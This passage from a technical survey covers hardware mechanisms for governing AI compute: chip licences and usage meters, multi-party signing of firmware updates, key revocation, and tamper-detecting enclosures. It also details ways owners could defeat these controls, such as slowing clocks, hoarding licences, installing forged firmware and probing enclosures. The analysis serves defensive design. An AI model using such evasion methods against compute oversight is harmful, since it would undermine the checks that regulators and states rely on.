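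Petrie's remedy for shared flaws is to put several types of block on the same chip.

| Type of block | What it avoids relying on | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Licence counter combined with a block number | Random numbers | About 2,000 one-time bits for daily licences over five years |
| Secret key shared with the authority | Public-key cryptography | A 256-bit secret key |
| Long list of secret bits shared with the authority | Any cryptography | 10,000 secret bits |

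In the last type, the nonce selects 50 of the secret bits, and a valid licence must contain them. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half of the secret bits, so an attacker would typically still have to guess 25 of the 50. Petrie calculates that trying all the combinations at one guess a second would take about a year. Some nonces would take less time because they happen to select more of the bits that earlier licences have revealed.

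The two types of block that share secrets with the authority bring back the risk that an attacker reads those secrets from the chip, so Petrie would give each block different secrets. A mixture of types would still improve on 10,000 identical blocks if each type controls enough essential work that the chip is useless without it.

### Clocks, cycles and operations

A licence has to measure use in some unit. O'Gara and colleagues list many candidates, including energy and the amount of data moved to memory, but most of the discussion is about time, clock cycles and arithmetic operations.

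| Meter | What the chip needs | How an owner might cheat | Can the owner save up use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time clock | Accurate time, even after a power cut | Slow or stop the clock | Only until the licence's expiry date |
| Cycle counter | A count that the owner cannot alter | Interfere with the count | Yes, by keeping licences unused |
| Operation counter | Protected counts from every kind of arithmetic unit | Use units that the meter misses | Yes, by keeping licences unused or leaving a licensed chip idle |

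Petrie chose clock cycles for the firmware design because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow the time a chip is switched on. The aim was only to enable or disable chips, so finer measurement was unnecessary. Chips probably also have several internal clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering. But idle cycles count against the licence as much as busy ones.

Counting operations fits existing regulation better. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accordingly proposes giving each chip a budget of operations and requiring outside approval to exceed it.

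A chip's meter measures only that chip's work, not the size of the whole training run. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes 10<sup>21</sup> from each of 10,000 chips, or 10<sup>20</sup> from each of 100,000. An owner could therefore stay within a lower limit per chip by using more chips, so the regulator would have to add up all the licences it had given that owner. The meter must also cover every relevant kind of arithmetic, because one that counted only floating-point operations would miss work done on the integer units, which chips can also use for fast matrix multiplication.

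The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but engineers designed them to find faults and improve performance. O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset them. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest approach, but also the weakest against a hostile owner. The counters might be adequate for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate.

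A better meter could also keep its count through a power cut, so that owners wouldn't lose a part-used licence. Flash memory is too slow to record every operation, and writing to it that often would wear it out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count perhaps once an hour, and fitting a capacitor with enough energy to save the final count when the power fails. Designers would have to assume that some owners will cut the power at the worst possible moment.

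### Saved-up licences

Refusing a licence has no effect until the owner has used up the existing ones. Suppose an owner has 20,000 chips and leaves half switched off for a year while collecting a monthly licence for each. If the regulator then stops issuing licences, the 10,000 idle chips can run for a year on the saved licences.

In the firmware paper, Petrie responds by requiring each chip to show, through remote attestation, that it has used its earlier licences before it can renew. Chips that had been off all year could not show this. The regulator would then have to trust the chip's attestation key as well as its meter.

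An expiry date would deal with hoarding more directly, but the chip would need a trustworthy real-time clock. O'Gara and colleagues suggest correcting the clock continuously for temperature and pressure, and warn that an owner might try to change its speed by altering its surroundings or power supply. A clock that ran 10 per cent slow would stretch a 30-day licence to just over 33 days, and a stopped clock would keep the licence from ever expiring.

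Embedded off-switches prevent anyone from collecting licences for chips that are switched off, because each licence works only with a nonce from a running block. Allowances could still build up inside the chip. Petrie's blocks count operations, so a chip that received a full day's allowance every day but worked at half its capacity would save half a day's allowance each day. After 100 days, it could run at full capacity for another 50 days without a new licence, as long as it never lost power. A limit on the stored allowance would prevent most of this, but Petrie's description does not include one.

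Regulators must also decide what an unlicensed chip can still do. Petrie's designs stop it from working altogether, whereas RAND's 2024 proposal would let it run at 1 per cent of its performance. According to Ansari, RAND noted that this resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that restricts some processor features to customers who have bought a licence. At 1 per cent, an owner of 100,000 unlicensed chips would still have the capacity of 1,000 unrestricted ones.

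Legitimate owners need some reserve of licensed computing time, because the connection to the licensing authority may fail. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to send new ones by satellite or deliver them on a storage device. But a reserve that covers a week's outage also lets a state that breaks an agreement keep computing at full capacity for a week after it receives its last licence.

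## Remote updates and withdrawal of compromised keys

A chip that checks licences in firmware may stay in use for five years or more, and somebody will probably find a flaw in the code during that time. The rules may also change. For example, if developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, regulators may want to lower a limit on operations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that owners might have to install new firmware about every three months. Otherwise, the guarantee processor, a separate processor that checks the rules in a flexHEG device, would block the accelerator.

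The update channel is also the most valuable target in the system. Altering a chip's wiring bypasses the licence check on that chip alone, but an attacker who can sign firmware can write a version without the check, and every chip that trusts the signature will load it. The forged firmware could also raise the stored minimum version so high that the chip rejects every later genuine release. An attacker could use the same signing key to shut down chips that belong to others.

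### From a signed release to running code

An update takes six steps:

1. The approving parties review the new firmware and sign its hash and version number.
2. The owner obtains the file by any route and passes it to the chip.
3. The firmware already running checks the signatures and the version number, then writes the new image to a spare area of flash memory, leaving the old image in place.
4. The chip restarts, and its start-up code repeats the checks in case somebody has altered the flash memory in the meantime.
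5. If the new firmware starts properly, it raises the stored minimum version.
6. The chip signs a statement of the version it is running and the minimum it will accept.

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because if the chip raised the minimum first and the new image then failed to start, the chip would have no firmware it could load. Keeping the old image until the new one works avoids this, but it lets the owner go back to the old version until the minimum rises. The final statement therefore needs to include the minimum. Petrie (2024) says in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that chipmakers may have to add it to existing attestation reports.

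Without a way to recover, a failed update could disable thousands of chips at once. NIST SP 800-193, a US guideline on firmware resilience, covers recovery as well as protecting firmware and detecting changes to it. The industry group CHIPS Alliance cites the guideline in its specification for Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. On a governance chip, an owner could deliberately make an update fail so that the recovery image restores older firmware. The recovery image should therefore either meet the current minimum version or do nothing except accept a new update.

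A version counter blocks a flawed release only on chips that have already installed a later one. Suppose version 6 has a flaw and version 7 repairs it. A chip that has installed version 7 will reject version 6, but a chip still on version 5 will accept either, so its owner can install version 6 and stay on it. Petrie notes that one flawed release remains usable indefinitely on every chip last updated before it.

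The counter can also run out. In CHIPS Alliance's specification, Caliptra's fuses store the minimum version as a 128-bit bitmap, which implies that it can be raised at most 128 times. The counter would last more than ten years at one increase a month, but less than two and a half at one a week. The chipmaker can use fewer bits by raising the minimum only for releases that repair a security flaw or change a rule. CHIPS Alliance also describes a Caliptra fuse that disables the version check altogether. A governance chip would have to stop its owner from burning that fuse.

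Restarting a chip interrupts its work, and in Petrie's firmware design it also forfeits the unused part of a licence. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question how to update governance firmware on a running chip while still resisting attacks. During a restart, fixed code checks the new image before anything else runs. In a live update, the old firmware has to check its own replacement instead, so an attacker who has already exploited a flaw in the old version could interfere. The new code would also rely on keys and usage counts from memory that the attacker may have changed.

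Restarts may be tolerable during training. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or more than eight a day. Operators could use some of these pauses to install updates, though an interruption does not necessarily restart every chip. A service that answers users around the clock could update a few machines at a time.

### Requiring several signatures

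Consumer devices usually accept firmware signed with the manufacturer's key alone. For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne propose requiring signatures from *k* of *n* authorised parties, so that no single party can impose new restrictions. The guarantee processor hashes the new firmware and ignores signatures from anyone not on its list. It also ignores signers it has already counted, so that one party cannot reach *k* by submitting its own signature repeatedly. It checks each remaining signature against the signer's public key and accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures.

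If five states hold one key each and the device requires three signatures, a thief needs three keys to forge an update. Blocking a genuine update takes three refusals, because if only two states refuse, the other three can still approve it. When a device requires *k* of *n* signatures, forging an update takes *k* keys and blocking one takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines how states might set up such a process, gives the number of votes needed to block as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.

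A lost key has the same effect as a permanent refusal. The table shows the trade-off for five keys, using invented odds. Over the life of the system, each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen and a 5 per cent chance of being permanently lost, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Keys needed to forge | Refusals needed to block | Chance that thieves can forge an update | Chance that lost keys block all updates |
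|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |

The real risks would be less independent. If all five states kept their keys in the same model of hardware security module, a protected device for storing keys, one flaw in that model could expose every state's keys. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places to guard against loss, but each extra copy also increases the risk of theft.

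Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a parameter within a set range might need only a smaller majority. With five parties, this could mean four signatures for new code and three to adjust a computing limit. The device itself would have to enforce the range. Otherwise, three parties could set the limit to zero and stop every chip.

### Updates that change the approvers

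An update could also change who approves later updates or how many signatures they need. This is useful when a state joins the agreement or a party needs to replace a stolen key, but it is also dangerous. If any three of the five parties could approve such a change, they could remove the other two and then reduce the requirement to one signature. A change to the approvers should therefore need at least as many signatures as any other change.

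A high threshold for editing the list is not enough if an ordinary update can replace the code that counts the signatures. The designer would have to keep that code in a separate part of the firmware with its own, higher threshold.

Existing systems have comparable rules. The Update Framework, an open specification for securing software updates, accepts new root keys only if enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys sign them. OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust chip, lets a new owner install keys only if the chip's creator or current owner endorses them, according to its *Ownership Transfer* document. An older version of that document also allows restrictions that later transfers cannot revoke. In a governance chip, the approving parties would need to control ownership transfers, since a buyer who controlled them could install its own keys.

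### Making owners install an update

Voluntary updates are enough for a mechanism that only reports on the chip's use, because the attestation shows which firmware version the chip is running. A mechanism that restricts use needs a way to enforce updates, since an owner who dislikes a new rule could otherwise ignore the update. Petrie and Aarne propose putting a minimum firmware version in each licence, so that when the current licence runs out, a chip with older firmware cannot use the next one.

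A withdrawn version can keep running for as long as one licence lasts. Suppose the authority issues 90-day licences and withdraws version 8 today. A chip that renewed its licence yesterday can run version 8 for another 89 days. If renewals are spread evenly, half the chips will still have valid licences for version 8 after 45 days. The delay is longer if owners have saved up licences.

An owner can also exploit the flaw while the repair is being prepared. If engineers take 20 days to write and test the repair and the approvers take another 10 to sign it, an owner who knew of the flaw from the start and renewed a 90-day licence just before the withdrawal could exploit it for 120 days. Seven-day licences would cut that to 37 days, but the owner would have to renew about 52 times a year instead of four.

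Forced updating also depends on the old firmware still enforcing licences. If the flaw lets an owner switch off the licence check, the expiry date has no effect. A restart would not help if the owner could trigger the flaw again before the chip checked for a licence. Petrie's embedded off-switches avoid this problem because a firmware flaw cannot change their fixed circuits.

*International Security Applications* describes an alternative in which the firmware has an expiry date enforced by an onboard clock. Early versions might last one month, so engineers could repair flaws quickly, and later versions could last longer. This applies the same date to all chips and avoids sending each its own licence, but it requires a clock that the owner cannot slow or stop.

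The same paper considers a looser arrangement in which states attest to the version they are running and face retaliation if they fall behind. One state could delay its update until the others had installed theirs. Because the other states' chips would block a return to the earlier version, the delaying state would be the only one still able to break the new rule.

### When the approvers disagree

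Expiry dates give approvers new leverage. If every party must sign each update, any one of them can refuse, and all the chips will stop working once the expiry date passes. That party might demand concessions in return for its signature. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the mechanism on its own chips could do more damage by refusing, because it would disable its rivals' chips while keeping its own running.

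Without a veto, a majority could also write rules that slow a type of chip used mainly by one state, or threaten to do so to make that state share its technology. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore predicts that major states will insist on a veto. Smaller states could share one, with their bloc acting as a single approver. But a system that requires unanimity can adopt only the rules that its most risk-tolerant member will accept, and adding members makes agreement slower.

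The paper's basic proposal would require unanimity for new rules but let a majority extend the life of the current ones. A deadlock would leave the old rules in force instead of stopping the chips. With three approvers, any two could extend the firmware's life or, by refusing to sign, prevent the extension.

Extensions could also help a state cheat. All the approvers might sign a stricter update after learning of a new danger, while a few secretly extend the previous version for use in their own data centres. Chips that received only the extension could not detect that the update existed. Attestation would reveal the extended version on any chips that the state presented for checking, but the state could claim that others had been lost in transit and run them in a secret facility.

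One remedy is to keep each approver's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions. Under a three-of-five rule, any two groups of three share at least one member, so two conflicting versions could not both get enough signatures if every device worked properly. The paper leaves the details for further research. Petrie and Aarne also note that a party's signature proves that it approved an update, but proving that it did not approve one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key.

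### Delivery to isolated sites

A courier can carry updates, like licences, to an isolated data centre on a storage device. The chip checks the signatures itself, so a dishonest courier could delay an update but could not alter it unnoticed.

Delivering licences by hand frequently would be a burden, so Petrie and Aarne suggest using data diodes. A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. It could bring in licences every day without letting anyone send model weights out through it.

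A one-way link works well for a signed file that is the same for every chip, such as the periodic broadcast updates proposed in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024). It also works for licences that the authority can prepare without hearing from the chip. But Petrie's embedded off-switches have to send out their random numbers before they can get a licence. Chips also need to send data out to attest that an update is in place, so the operator would have to provide a second channel and inspect what passes through it.

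### A baseline that nobody can revoke

A chip whose firmware or licence has expired could keep running under a baseline ruleset, a set of permitted uses that no later update can take away. Petrie and colleagues compare the ruleset to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a cluster too small to be dangerous, or specific workloads that the authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place.

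This would make expiry less drastic and give the approvers less power over owners. States might accept majority voting more readily if losing a vote still left them with useful chips. But they would probably not accept a permanent ban on advanced AI research, so they would still want a veto if the baseline excluded such research.

The drawback is that nobody can reliably repair the baseline without the user's cooperation. If the authorities could force a change, they could also take away the permitted uses. Any owner could reach a flaw in the baseline by letting the licence expire. The small-cluster rule would be especially vulnerable, since the chip has to verify that the cluster has too little outside bandwidth to form part of a larger one. An owner who found a way to fake that measurement could use the method on every chip with the same baseline.

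Petrie and Aarne also see no simple way to decide how much the baseline should allow. A generous baseline lets owners do without licences, while a very restrictive one gives them little protection. *International Security Applications* describes baselines as very hard to build into early versions of flexHEG and suggests adding them later.

### Replacing a stolen key

Withdrawing a key is harder than withdrawing a firmware version, because someone who steals the key can sign new firmware with any version number. Using a different key for each purpose limits the damage.

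| Key | What a thief could do | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Root key, whose public half or fingerprint is in the chip's fuses | Authorise firmware for every chip that trusts it | Switch to a spare root key installed at the factory |
| Firmware signing key, endorsed by the root key | Sign firmware without a licence check | Endorse a new key and make chips reject the old one |
| Licence signing key | Issue unlimited licences | Replace its public half through a firmware update, if it is stored there |
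| Device identity key | Pose as one chip | Remove that chip from the register |

An update can replace the regulator's public key in Petrie's firmware design, but not in the embedded off-switch, where the key is part of the circuits. If someone stole the matching private key, every embedded off-switch in the affected batch would accept forged licences permanently, unless the designer had included spare keys and a way to block the compromised one.

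Fuses limit the number of spare keys. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra gives the manufacturer 4 revocation bits for elliptic-curve keys, 32 for LMS keys, and 4 for keys of the newer ML-DSA type. Burning a bit permanently bars the matching key. At least one key has to remain, or the chip can't accept any firmware.

The order again matters. The chipmaker first signs a good firmware release with the spare key and installs it on the chip. The chip should burn the bit for the stolen key only after it has started from that release. If it burned the bit first, it would reject its existing firmware and might not start.

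Until the chip burns that bit, it will also accept the thief's firmware. An owner who wants an unrestricted chip can install the forgery and never perform the revocation. Expiring licences do not prevent this, since the forged firmware need not check them. The forged firmware might also burn the bits for the genuine spare keys, if the chip lets ordinary firmware do so. Revocation therefore protects chips whose owners cooperate and chips that have already moved to the new key, but it cannot recover a chip whose owner has already installed the forgery. For this reason, requiring several keys for each update is more important than having many spares.

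### Three cases of lost or misused keys

According to press and security-industry reports, criminals who broke into Nvidia in 2022 published two of its code-signing certificates. Other attackers then used them to make malicious programs look like Nvidia software. The certificates had expired, but Windows could reportedly still accept some drivers signed with them. An expiry date gives no protection if the device checking the signature does not enforce it.

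In 2023, a criminal group reportedly leaked private keys stolen from the computer maker MSI, including some used for Intel Boot Guard, a secure boot system for PCs. Boot Guard relies on a key fingerprint stored in one-time fuses, so a manufacturer cannot simply send a new fingerprint to machines it has already sold.

In the 2024 case known as PKfail, researchers reported that hundreds of computer models from several manufacturers used a test key as the platform key, which controls the settings for secure boot. The supplier had labelled the key as untrustworthy, and its private half had leaked. OpenTitan guards against this kind of mistake. According to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, each type of key works only at certain stages of a chip's life, and test keys work only on unlocked test chips and on chips in the state used for returns. A production chip would reject test keys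 even if somebody left them in its memory.

These cases involved PC software and firmware, so they cannot be used to estimate how often AI chipmakers might lose keys. They do weaken the case for any design that depends on a large, experienced company keeping one key secret for years.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could derive an elliptic-curve private key from its public key, without anyone breaking into the chipmaker. The chipmaker has to choose root keys before a chip leaves the factory and may be unable to change them later, so they need protection early. Petrie and Aarne therefore want firmware updates to use quantum-resistant signatures.

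These signatures need larger keys. An ML-DSA-87 public key is 2,592 bytes, compared with 133 for a P-521 elliptic-curve key, according to Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys*. Storing several would use a lot of protected memory. Microchip avoids this by storing only a hash of each key and including the full key in the firmware image. The start-up code hashes the supplied key and compares the result with the stored value. Caliptra's stored hash is 48 bytes (384 bits).

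A chip can also require two kinds of signature. CHIPS Alliance lists a fuse setting in an earlier Caliptra design that made the chip check both an elliptic-curve signature and an LMS signature. An attacker would have to break both methods to forge an update. Caliptra's developers added LMS first and ML-DSA-87 later, according to CHIPS Alliance's 2025 roadmap.

LMS complicates backups. Each LMS key consists of many smaller keys, and the signer must use each smaller key only once, because reuse can let an attacker forge signatures. An approver that restored an old backup could accidentally reuse a smaller key if the backup did not record which ones had been used. ML-DSA does not limit keys to a single use.

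### Identity keys and chips that are offline

When someone steals a chip's identity key, the register's keeper marks the key as revoked, and anyone who checks the current register will reject attestations signed with that key. The chip does not need to receive anything.

Revocation is harder when isolated chips check one another. Petrie and Aarne describe clusters in which each guarantee processor looks up the others' public keys in a local table before exchanging encrypted data. A processor with an old table would keep trusting a stolen identity. The thief could then read data from the chips that shared their encryption keys with that identity, or send false data in their name. A licence could specify the oldest table that the chip may use, just as it can for firmware. A list of 10,000 revoked identities at 32 bytes each would take up 320 kilobytes, which is small enough to carry on a storage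 device or send through a one-way link.

Someone also has to maintain the table. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring chip manufacturing publish its own version, so that others can compare them. A false or wrongly removed entry would then show up as a disagreement between versions.

How to restore trust after a larger leak depends on which keys leaked. A thief who gets the chipmaker's key for certifying identities can certify chips that do not exist, but the real chips' private keys are still secret. The chipmaker can therefore use a new key to recertify the genuine public keys on its factory list, without touching the hardware. If the chips' private keys leak, a remote verifier can no longer tell a real chip from a copy, so the chips need new identities based on a secret that the thief does not have.

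Caliptra has some of the parts needed to replace compromised keys. Its start-up code derives keys from a 512-bit seed and 256 bits of "field entropy", which CHIPS Alliance lists among Caliptra's fuses. In this kind of scheme, the keys for later stages also depend on the firmware the chip has loaded. If a firmware flaw exposes only one of these later keys, repaired firmware produces a different key, and the chip can use the underlying secret to certify the replacement. If the seed has leaked as well, the owner may have to bring the chip to an inspector or replace it.

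A chipmaker cannot leak identity keys that it never held. *Breaking the Trust Dependence on Third Party Processes for Reconfigurable Secure Hardware* (Coughlin, Cusack and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to firmware signing on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. At first start-up, the device generated its own key pair, signed one approved configuration and kept the private key inside. After that, it would sign a new configuration only if the update met a policy built into the current one. The manufacturer could not override the policy, even if a government ordered it to.

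For governance, that policy could require three of five signatures. The prototype shows that a device on sale in 2019 could manage its own updates, but the researchers assumed the manufacturer was honest at the start and left software errors and side-channel attacks out of their threat model. Their design also puts a firmware signing key inside every device. An owner who extracted the key could load any firmware onto that device, so the scheme removes the risk of a leak at the chipmaker but requires strong physical protection for each chip.

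## Physical enclosures that show or answer tampering

Licence checks, signed updates and identity keys all fail if the owner can reach the circuits that hold them. Designers can harden those circuits, but according to *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018), chip development is so long and costly that not every chip in a device gets this protection. Manufacturers of high-security modules therefore put all the chips inside one enclosure. The enclosure may only preserve signs of an intrusion for a later inspector, or it may contain sensors that detect the intrusion and make the device respond.

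### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Opening a sealed case breaks or deforms the seal in a way that is hard to undo. The inspector records what the seal looks like when fitting it and checks it against that record on the next visit, while cameras cover the time in between. Petrie and Aarne expect seals and cameras to be fairly simple to adapt to accelerators, since data centres usually have cameras already and a seal probably doesn't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism.

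Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat inspectors as a substitute for secure chips. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. States could start this immediately, whereas relying on chips to report their own location would first require better protection for their private keys. But a state would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The inspectors would also need to control the cameras, because an owner who controlled them could substitute old footage.

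Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, though they think doing this across a large share of a data centre without anyone noticing would be difficult. O'Gara and colleagues suggest mounting parts so that any disassembly is obvious, and embedding them in materials that are hard to work with.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's method of inspecting a random sample also works for seals. Suppose an owner has altered a share *a* of a large fleet, inspectors examine *n* chips at random, and each examination of an altered chip reveals the alteration with probability *d*. The chance of finding at least one is

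$$1 - (1 - ad)^n$$

If the owner has altered 5 per cent of the chips and inspectors examine 60 without missing any alterations, they will find at least one altered chip with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95 per cent. If each examination has only a 50 per cent chance of detecting an alteration, the probability falls to about 78 per cent. The table gives the results for 60 inspections.

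| Share of chips altered | Every alteration caught | Half caught | One in ten caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 1% | 45% | 26% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 3% | 0.6% |

The chance that sampling finds an altered chip depends heavily on the share of chips altered and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. If the same share is altered, 60 inspections work about as well on a million chips as on 10,000. Sampling is therefore good at finding an owner who unlocks chips in bulk to avoid licences, but poor at finding one who alters ten devices to join two clusters that are supposed to be separate.

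The formula also assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of success. If "half caught" instead means an even chance that the owner has found a perfect way to reseal the case, sixty inspections would succeed about 48 per cent of the time, and further inspections could never raise that above 50 per cent. Using several unrelated kinds of seal helps because one trick is less likely to defeat them all.

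Inspectors can only sample the chips they are shown, so they have to treat any chips reported lost as suspect.

For a covert adversary, even a 78 per cent chance of discovery is a serious risk, and a second round with a fresh sample raises the chance to 95 per cent. Sampling does not deter a state that breaks the agreement openly, or an owner who expects to finish the forbidden work before the next visit.

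### Walls that sense an intrusion

To stop such an owner, the enclosure has to react during the attack. The first generation of enclosures did this with a conductive mesh, according to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022). The mesh is a thin track that winds back and forth across the wall with very narrow gaps. A circuit inside passes a small current through the track and measures its resistance. If a drill cuts the track, the current stops and the circuit raises an alarm.

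An attacker might join two points of the track with a wire and then cut the track between them without stopping the current. Measuring capacitance, the amount of charge that neighbouring tracks hold at a given voltage, makes this harder. Capacitance can change when someone removes part of the wall or brings a metal tool close, even if no track breaks.

However, capacitance also drifts with the environment. *The Wiretap Channel* describes how the sensor must tolerate this drift while still reacting to an attack. A low alarm threshold causes false alarms, which would interrupt work in a cluster of thousands of chips even if they were rare for any one chip. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attacker make larger changes without being detected.

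Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances, temperature and how fast the temperature changes. If each sensor can trigger the response independently, an attacker cannot disable the response by cutting a single wire. O'Gara and colleagues suggest making the protections check one another, so that an attacker cannot take the system apart and study each protection separately.

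### Radio waves inside the case

A mesh has to wrap around everything it protects, which is awkward for a whole server. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) uses radio waves instead. One antenna inside a metal case transmits and another receives. The waves bounce off the surfaces inside, so the received signal is a kind of fingerprint of the interior. The system records a reference when the case is closed, keeps measuring, and raises an alarm when a new measurement differs too much from the reference.

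The researchers tested this with a robot that pushed needles through holes in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system detected needles 0.1 millimetres thick once they were at least 16 millimetres inside. Detection was harder in a running server because its fans and changing temperature also altered the signal, so they recorded 300 measurements of normal operation and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most. Over ten days, they inserted 1-millimetre needles to a depth of 40 millimetres at 117 positions. With the threshold set high enough to avoid any false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 positions, and cheap commercial transceivers detected it at 90 to 108.

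These rates would be less reassuring against a chip's owner. The 117 positions were in the region the antennas covered well, and an owner with a spare server could search for gaps in the coverage. Detection was weak close to the case wall. The researchers tested only metal needles, and they suggest that a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect. The case already had holes, so the experiment did not include drilling, which could itself set off the alarm. Each measurement took 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap transceivers, though neither was optimised for speed.

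*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) considers a stronger attacker, who builds a copy of the case, learns what the normal signal looks like and transmits a false one. To counter this, the system uses a circuit board with 64 small reflectors, each with two settings, and keeps changing the pattern of settings. The attacker does not know which of the 2<sup>64</sup> possible patterns is in use, and so cannot predict which signal to imitate.

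The reflectors also affect how much radio spectrum the system needs. In a desktop computer with 250 needle positions, the system missed none of the needles when it used a signal 7 gigahertz wide, but a signal that wide may break spectrum rules. With a signal only 20 megahertz wide, it missed 77 per cent at one of the better frequencies. Among 50 random reflector patterns at that frequency, the miss rate ranged from 36 to 70 per cent. The researchers also propose a way to choose a good pattern without knowing where the attack will come from.

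### Keys made from the wall itself

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret key from its own tiny physical irregularities. In an enclosure PUF, the irregular object is the mesh in the wall, and the device uses it in four steps:

1. When the power comes on, a circuit inside measures small differences in capacitance across the mesh, which arise by chance during manufacture.
2. It computes a key from these measurements.
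3. It uses that key to decrypt the other keys and data that the device needs.
4. It then switches to monitoring the wall, and deletes the key and the decrypted data if the wall changes.

If someone drills through the wall while the power is off, the measurements change, the second step produces the wrong key, and the data stays unreadable. This protects the data without a battery. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* presents a cover that needs no battery and says that batteries and specialised manufacturing equipment have held back adoption of older designs. Staat and colleagues note that PUF covers can protect circuit boards but are not easy to extend to whole systems. More common PUFs, which derive a key from a chip's memory cells, do not protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

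Petrie and Aarne note that generating the key from the physical unclonable function (PUF) might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. They would therefore pair the PUF with active sensors that respond in about a millisecond.

The key is also exposed while the device is using it, because it travels along wires and sits in registers where an attacker may be able to read it with a microscopic probe or a laser. Some PUFs can generate many different keys so that no single key has to appear often, but a device still needs the same key every time it decrypts the same stored data. A better defence is to arrange the parts so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

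The most serious limit is that losing the key stops an accelerator only if the accelerator cannot run without the encrypted data, which might be its firmware or the calibration values that tune its circuits. But if every chip uses the same firmware, one unencrypted copy would unlock them all, and a rogue employee at the chipmaker could leak it. Calibration values that differ from chip to chip would be better, as long as the attacker cannot obtain the tuning procedure and work out new ones.

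### Power while the machine is off

Active sensors need constant power, even during storage and shipping. Staat and colleagues treat any loss of power as a breach, because someone could have altered the monitor while it was off. A battery inside or outside the enclosure can keep the sensors running. O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering chips throughout shipment, much as refrigerated goods are kept cold.

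Whether an enclosure needs a battery depends partly on how it responds to tampering. If the keys are in memory that loses its contents without power, an attacker who cuts the supply erases them. Physically disabling the chip takes energy at the moment of the attack, so the enclosure has to contain a charged capacitor or another energy store that the attacker cannot drain first. The designer also has to decide what happens to an honest owner's accelerator if its battery runs flat in storage.

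### What happens after an alarm

The right response depends on whether the aim is to protect a secret, expose the tampering or take the accelerator out of use.

| Response | What it achieves | Can it be added to existing accelerators? |
|---|---|---|
| Erase keys and data | Protects secrets and stops the device from signing reports in its own name | Yes, for keys kept in an added processor |
| Stop sending an "all OK" signal | Tells the verifier which device to investigate | Yes, if the added hardware can send messages |
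| Erase a start-up key or calibration values | Stops the accelerator until someone restores what is missing | Only if the accelerator already depends on them |
| Discharge capacitors into the chip | Permanently damages vulnerable circuits | Yes, without changing the main die |
| Change many one-time elements in the chip | Makes the chip permanently unusable | No, the chipmaker has to design them in |
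| Physically break or burn the die | Destroys the chip and any secrets in it | Possibly, with a modified package or cooler |

Commercial security modules usually respond to tampering by erasing their keys, because their purpose is to protect secrets. Erasing keys is weak protection on its own for a limit on how a chip is used. A chip that has lost its identity key can no longer attest to anything, but its arithmetic circuits still work. Some commercial modules also delete a key that the device needs to start.

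An "all OK" signal reveals tampering when it stops. Each accelerator frequently sends a signed message, and the verifier investigates any device that misses one. An attacker who cuts the cable or destroys the transmitter therefore sets off an alarm. To avoid the alarm, the attacker would have to forge the messages, so the enclosure must erase the signing key before anyone can copy it. A state that no longer cares about investigations can ignore the signal.

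Petrie and colleagues suggest permanently disabling a chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses on it. Petrie and Aarne describe a version with antifuses, which start out disconnected and connect permanently under high voltage. The designer would scatter thousands or millions of them across the chip and design it to work only with a particular pattern of connections. Petrie and Aarne call this highly effective, presumably because an attacker would have to repair so many connections. Capacitors are simpler to add to existing chips.

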